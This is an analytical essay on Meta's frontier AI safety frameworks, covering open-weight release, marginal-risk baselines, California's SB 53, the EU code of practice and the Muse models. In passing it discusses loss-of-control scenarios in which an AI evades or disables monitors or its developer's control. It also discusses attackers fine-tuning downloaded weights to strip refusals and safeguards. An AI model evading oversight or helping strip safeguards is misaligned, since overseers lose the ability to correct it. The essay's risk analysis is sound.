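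But readers of the summaries could easily miss these results. In its launch post for Muse Spark, Meta wrote that the model lacked the autonomy and hazardous tendencies needed for the cyber and loss-of-control scenarios. It also wrote that the model, as deployed, was within safe margins in every category. Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* applied the first claim to biological and chemical threats, the one domain where Meta had found a high risk before safeguards.

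Meta's models have had few outside checks. Apart from Apollo's work, an external team of human testers found a handful of ways around Muse Spark's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. Meta also used PropensityBench, which University of Maryland researchers developed with Scale AI, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, a data company, in 2025. Using an outside benchmark limits Meta's freedom to design a convenient test, but Meta still ran the test itself. Nothing suggests that any outside tester could have delayed the release.

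Independent researchers can check some of Meta's assessments without its permission. Meta published the automated parts of its Llama 3 cyber tests, and anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the public tests on Code World Model or add the fine-tuning that Song and colleagues left out. They can't do this with Muse Spark or Muse Wonder, because Meta's most important finding about both concerns what the models could do without safeguards, and outsiders can test that only if Meta gives them a version with the safeguards removed.

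## How far open-weight release explains the narrow scope

Both of Meta's 2025 risk domains concern people who misuse a model. Meta was then the best-known American company releasing open-weight models, and it may have chosen these domains because a company that publishes weights worries mainly about what strangers will do with them. Meta has never given this as its reason, and its public arguments for openness, the wording of its two frameworks and the order of events only partly support the explanation.

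### What a developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can change them more freely and run them on their own machines. The developer can't withdraw them, and can't monitor or moderate their use. It therefore loses most of the remedies it would otherwise have after release.

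Meta gave four examples of mitigations in 2025, and open release weakens three of them. Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse, but a downloader can remove the refusals with further training. Misuse filters work only if the person running the model leaves them on. Sanctions screening and geographic blocks control who downloads from Meta, but not who gets a copy from someone else. The fourth, a staged release that gives others time to prepare, keeps much of its value once the weights are public.

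In its 2025 framework, Meta took some account of this by planning to match its tests to the intended type of release. But the framework did not mention attackers who retrain the model, a strange omission for the company most committed to open weights. Meta did promise in general terms to assess how people might enhance a model's capabilities, which could include retraining. Seven months later, it published Code World Model's weights without testing what malicious fine-tuning could do.

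Oddly, Meta also wrote in the 2025 text that it would test safeguards against jailbreaks, using methods such as adversarial prompting, in models it was *not* considering for external release. It made no equivalent statement about models it planned to publish, which may be careless drafting. In April 2026, Meta extended these tests to all models and described the attackers it had in mind.

| Planned deployment, April 2026 | Attacker Meta assumes | How evaluators test cyber capability |
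|---|---|---|
| Internal use | None described for this case | The base model |
| Closed, through an app or programming interface | Someone with access to the interface and the best available jailbreaks | The base model, with added tools and scaffolding |
| Open weights, or an interface that allows fine-tuning | Someone who can also retrain the model | All of the above, plus fine-tuning |

If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it now also trains the model on material from the relevant risk domain to estimate the most an attacker could do with it. Meta must update its preparedness report if it later releases the weights of a closed model. One model can therefore get two ratings, a lower one for use in Meta's assistant and a higher one for open release. In this edition, the type of release affects how Meta tests for a risk but not which risks it lists.

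### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. The assessor identifies a threat, estimates the existing risk without open models, and describes current defences. The assessor then presents evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some of them, and that in many cases the research was too limited to establish the marginal risk.

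How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 1,000 groups seriously attempt some attack. With only the internet, 10 succeed, and with existing open models, 14 do. A new model would raise the number to 15 if its developer kept it behind a programming interface, and to 18 if anyone could download it. The open release then adds eight successful attacks compared with the internet alone, four compared with existing open models, and three compared with a closed release. A company that wants a small number can choose the baseline that gives one.

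The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, assessed the marginal risk of models with widely available weights in a July 2024 report. It compared them with closed models and with other technologies such as search engines. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time or rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act.

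A week earlier, Zuckerberg had published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that the starting point should be whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find through Google. This is the internet baseline, which gives eight attacks in the example. Six months later, Meta's framework defined uplift studies in which the control group could also use existing AI models, which lowers the figure to four. The framework was therefore more favourable to release than Zuckerberg's public test.

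Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding whether to release a particular model, but less so for deciding which risks belong in a framework, because it favours dangers that people can already measure. This puts loss of control at a disadvantage, since an uplift study can't measure the danger from a model that acts on its own.

### How openness could have shaped the list

Zuckerberg's letter is the most direct evidence that Meta's leadership connected openness with the choice of risks. He divided AI harms into intentional ones, where somebody uses a model to do damage, and unintentional ones, where a model does damage that nobody running it wanted. He put models that copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment in the second group, along with most science fiction catastrophes. He argued that open source should be significantly safer against unintentional harm because more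 people can scrutinise the systems.

By this reasoning, open release reduces the risk of loss of control, so a threshold that kept weights private to prevent it would have held back the supposed remedy. If the people who wrote the framework agreed with Zuckerberg, they had a principled reason to concentrate on deliberate misuse, where he conceded that openness might help people who intend harm. But his public letter doesn't record how they chose the framework's domains, and the framework doesn't repeat his argument.

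The argument is only partly right. Outsiders did find things in Meta's open models that the company had not tested for. But open-source software is safer partly because programmers can read the code, find the fault and distribute a fix. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, and a fix doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

Meta also had an incentive to keep the list short. In 2025 a model needed a moderate rating on every scenario before release, so adding a domain could only reduce the number of models Meta was free to release. Every developer has some incentive to do this, but it is stronger for one that releases open weights. A closed developer whose model crosses a threshold can add safeguards and still sell the product, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Meta would have found it much harder to release a model with open weights after the same result.

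Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg described any US policy that holds up new models, even by a month, as a serious risk to American leadership. He was talking about government policy, eighteen months after the first framework, so the remark shows only that he dislikes delay.

The incentive also fails to explain which domains Meta left out. If Meta had chosen its domains to keep its models publishable in the near future, it would likely have left out biological weapons, the domain most likely to stop a release. In the same month as Meta's framework, OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and chemical and biological risk is the only domain in which Meta has since reported a high rating. No Llama model was close to doing a researcher's job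 or disabling a monitor, so including the domain that covers those abilities would probably not have stopped a release for a year or more.

### What openness fails to explain

The omission of nuclear weapons and persuasion also counts against this explanation. Both risks involve outsiders misusing a model, which open weights make easier. For example, a developer can't stop a propagandist from using a downloaded model by closing an account. If openness had led Meta to concentrate on misuse by outsiders, both risks should have been strong candidates for inclusion. Marginal-risk reasoning explains their absence better, since scarce material limits what a model adds to a nuclear programme, and evidence of catastrophic harm from persuasion is hard to produce.

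Openness doesn't make loss of control irrelevant either. Suppose 10,000 people download an agent and a dangerous flaw appears a month later. Each of them can stop their own copy, but nobody can stop all the copies, and some owners won't want to stop theirs. The developer of a closed model could switch it off for everyone.

When Meta publishes a model's weights, it also voluntarily gives up its ability to monitor the copies that others run. Those users may or may not add their own monitoring. Meta's scenarios for loss of monitoring do not cover this, because they require the AI system to disable or evade the monitor.

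Retraining also undermines Meta's limits on misbehaviour. A model may score well on a test of honesty when Meta releases it and badly after someone else fine-tunes it over a weekend. The limits therefore describe only the version of an open model that Meta uploaded, whereas with a closed model they describe the system people will use.

Openness might have narrowed the list of risks without anyone wanting to avoid the subject of loss of control. In April 2026, Meta considered loss of control about as likely under any type of deployment. If publishing a model's weights doesn't change that likelihood, considering loss of control doesn't help in deciding whether to publish them. Two of Meta's three risk levels in 2025 concerned release, and people designing a test for release could have overlooked a danger that didn't depend on it.

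But in the same passage Meta linked misuse to both closed and open-weight deployments, so by its own account the danger from outsiders isn't limited to open models. Meta also gave too little support for the claim of similar probability. A model inside Meta may have access to the company's code, large amounts of computing power and other unreleased models. A downloaded copy has none of these, but it may also be unmonitored and impossible to recall. These differences affect the risk in opposite directions, and there is no reason to think they cancel out.

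OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, in all three of its risk domains, including AI self-improvement, and found that they did not reach its "high" level in any of them. A developer could therefore release open-weight models and still have a threshold for automated AI research, which Meta did not have at the time.

OpenAI's further tests do show some influence of openness. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the high level. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to biological capability, but it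 did not substantially advance what was already available.

OpenAI kept its full list of risks for an open model, but did its most demanding work on the two domains that Meta had chosen. This is roughly the effect one would expect openness to have, since it directs effort towards misuse without requiring a company to drop other risks. Google and Microsoft also published the weights of smaller models, Gemma and Phi, while their frameworks covered AI research or autonomy. They are weaker counterexamples than OpenAI because both companies kept their most capable models closed.

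### The turn to closed models

Meta added loss of control to its framework on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark, its first major model without open weights. At first sight, this timing fits the explanation that open-weight release had kept loss of control out of the framework, since closing the models would have removed that obstacle.

Meta had begun to change its position much earlier. In Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg promised to bring superintelligence to everyone and put its power in people's hands. The April 2026 framework opens with almost the same words. Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. A year earlier, he had presented openness as safer for almost every kind of harm.

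In its 2026 framework, Meta also dropped its stated intention to keep releasing models openly and kept only a statement that sharing weights has benefits. The 2025 framework had listed better monitoring of *open source* models after release as a research priority, and in 2026 Meta changed this to monitoring of models in general.

Meta had commercial reasons to close its models that were unrelated to loss of control. The Decoder suggested that Meta had to start earning back its enormous spending on infrastructure and staff. Fortune (2026) judged Muse Spark even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, since at first only selected partners had API access. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford to give Llama away because selling access to models wasn't its business. By October 2026, Meta was selling access. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder &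 Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* puts the price of Muse Wonder at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with subscriptions for the stronger version reportedly costing up to $200 a month.

The new framework and the closed model may have appeared a day apart because they had a common cause or were part of the same launch. Meta published the framework together with its safety report on Muse Spark, so any addition it made that spring would have coincided with the closed model. Meta also said in April that the new standards applied to all its frontier deployments, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". It would have had no reason to say this if it considered loss of control a concern only for closed models.

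### California's law and the European code

New regulation explains the 2026 additions better than the closed models do. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

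The definition covers three kinds of incident. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has its own list. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares the two lists with Meta's April 2026 framework.

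| Risk | SB 53 | EU code | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Full domain |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Emerging |
| Cyberattack | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes | Full domain |
| Extortion and fraud | Yes, on the same condition | Not listed separately | Within cybersecurity |
| Killing or injury by a model acting without oversight | Yes | Not listed separately | Emerging, as physical autonomy |
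| Loss of control | Yes, as evading control | Yes | Full domain |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | Absent |

Every item on California's list appears somewhere in Meta's framework, but manipulation, which only the European code lists, does not. California's list therefore fits the framework's scope better than open-weight release does, and it could explain why Meta named nuclear weapons as an emerging risk in 2026 but still did not mention persuasion.

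The framework's wording also matches SB 53's. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Meta adopted almost the same threshold and the same way of counting. Meta's example of physical autonomy describes a model acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase that also appears in the law. The same edition added extortion, which the law names, to Meta's fraud outcome.

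SB 53 may also explain why Meta's baseline now excludes general-purpose AI, a change Meta left out of its change log. The law doesn't count risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, as long as the source isn't a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a model's dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same ones. Meta's new baseline has much the same effect.

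The law also requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, including the loss-of-control risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Meta's April framework has an equivalent of each requirement, while the 2025 framework had no whistleblowing rules and no reports on internal use.

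Meta declined to sign the European code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Yet parts of the April framework closely resemble it. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and Meta's definition adds only "contain". The code calls for a reassessment every twelve months, or sooner if a company has reasonable grounds to believe that its framework's adequacy, or its adherence to the framework, has been materially undermined. Meta's promise is worded almost identically. The AI Act binds Meta in Europe whether or not it signs the code, so borrowing the text may have been an easy way to prepare for regulators.

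Meta does not credit either set of rules in its change log, and similar wording can come from a shared professional vocabulary. The rules also don't explain why Meta set no threshold for nuclear weapons, which are on both lists. Regulation probably determined which subjects Meta had to discuss, while Meta's judgement about the available tests determined which of them became full domains.

Neither set of rules exempts the most capable open-weight models. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, it would have faced the same legal pressure to address loss of control. The closed release was therefore probably not necessary for Meta to add the new domain.

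### New leadership and more capable models

Meta's AI leadership had also changed. In mid-2025, Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs by memo and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, in charge, according to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*. The lab's recruits came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, and all three had listed automated AI research as a risk when Meta had not. In March 2025, Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The paper warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves.

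Wang became Chief AI Officer, the post responsible for the whole evaluation and mitigation process under the April framework. He and his recruits could plausibly have caused both changes, since they came from companies that kept their best models closed and assessed them for autonomy. But Zuckerberg remained in charge, and he did not adopt the more alarmed view of AI. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* quotes him in October 2026 as favouring "normal guardrails" over an "anthropomorphic vision of AI". The new staff probably had more effect on how Meta wrote its tests for loss of control than on whether Zuckerberg feared it.

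The models had also changed, and this is the only explanation Meta itself has offered. In the July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. Five months earlier, the company had contrasted its chosen domains with unnamed theoretical risks. After the letter, automated AI research was hard to call theoretical, at least in its early forms. Yet Meta released Code World Model in September without a threshold for automated AI research, and did not add one until the following April. Greater capability gave Meta a reason to add the threshold, but the law better explains the timing.

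The rival explanations leave a modest role for openness in the 2026 change. They explain less about 2025, when Meta had no such law to comply with and a different team was in charge. Openness remains a reasonable partial explanation for the first framework's focus on misuse, alongside the shortage of tests and scepticism within the company about autonomous AI.

### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

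On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer's weights under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows people to modify and sell the model with few restrictions. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), the model suits always-on agents that run on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. It can work without an internet connection, so a copy can run without Meta or anyone else seeing what it does.

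In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He objected to the view that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he also warned against superintelligence falling under the control of a few people, companies or governments, or of "AI itself". He thus used loss of control as another argument for distributing AI widely.

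The argument for wide distribution is stronger when the risk is concentrated power than when it is a faulty model. If millions of people have capable AI systems, no single company can easily dominate the rest. But if they all run copies of the same model, wide distribution is likely to spread its flaws too.

The return to open weights did not narrow Meta's domains. Muse Wonder's model card covered the same three domains in October, and The Free Press Journal reports that Meta also claimed safeguards against radiological and nuclear misuse. This is weak evidence against the idea that openness determines which domains Meta covers, because Muse Wonder is closed and the Californian law was still in force.

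Openness may have a larger effect on which models the framework covers. Meta built Glimmer by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. A distilled model can acquire some of the larger model's abilities with far less computation, and Meta's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention the computation used to train the larger one. Glimmer could therefore stay below the computing limit while acquiring some knowledge from Muse Spark, which Meta had rated high for chemical and biological risk. It would then be in scope only if it met the comparative test, which depends on Meta's own prediction of what the model can do.

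A stronger open model would test the framework much harder. Shah (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Glimmer AI to challenge closed superintelligence models* that Meta planned to eventually release the main weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Under the April rules, Meta would first have to show that the risk was moderate or lower even if an attacker retrained the model. In April, Meta credited Muse Spark's refusals to filtered training data, safety training, and system-level guardrails. Someone who downloaded the weights could discard the guardrails and try to undo the safety training. The filtering is harder to reverse because the attacker would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, although a skilled group might manage that with published scientific papers.
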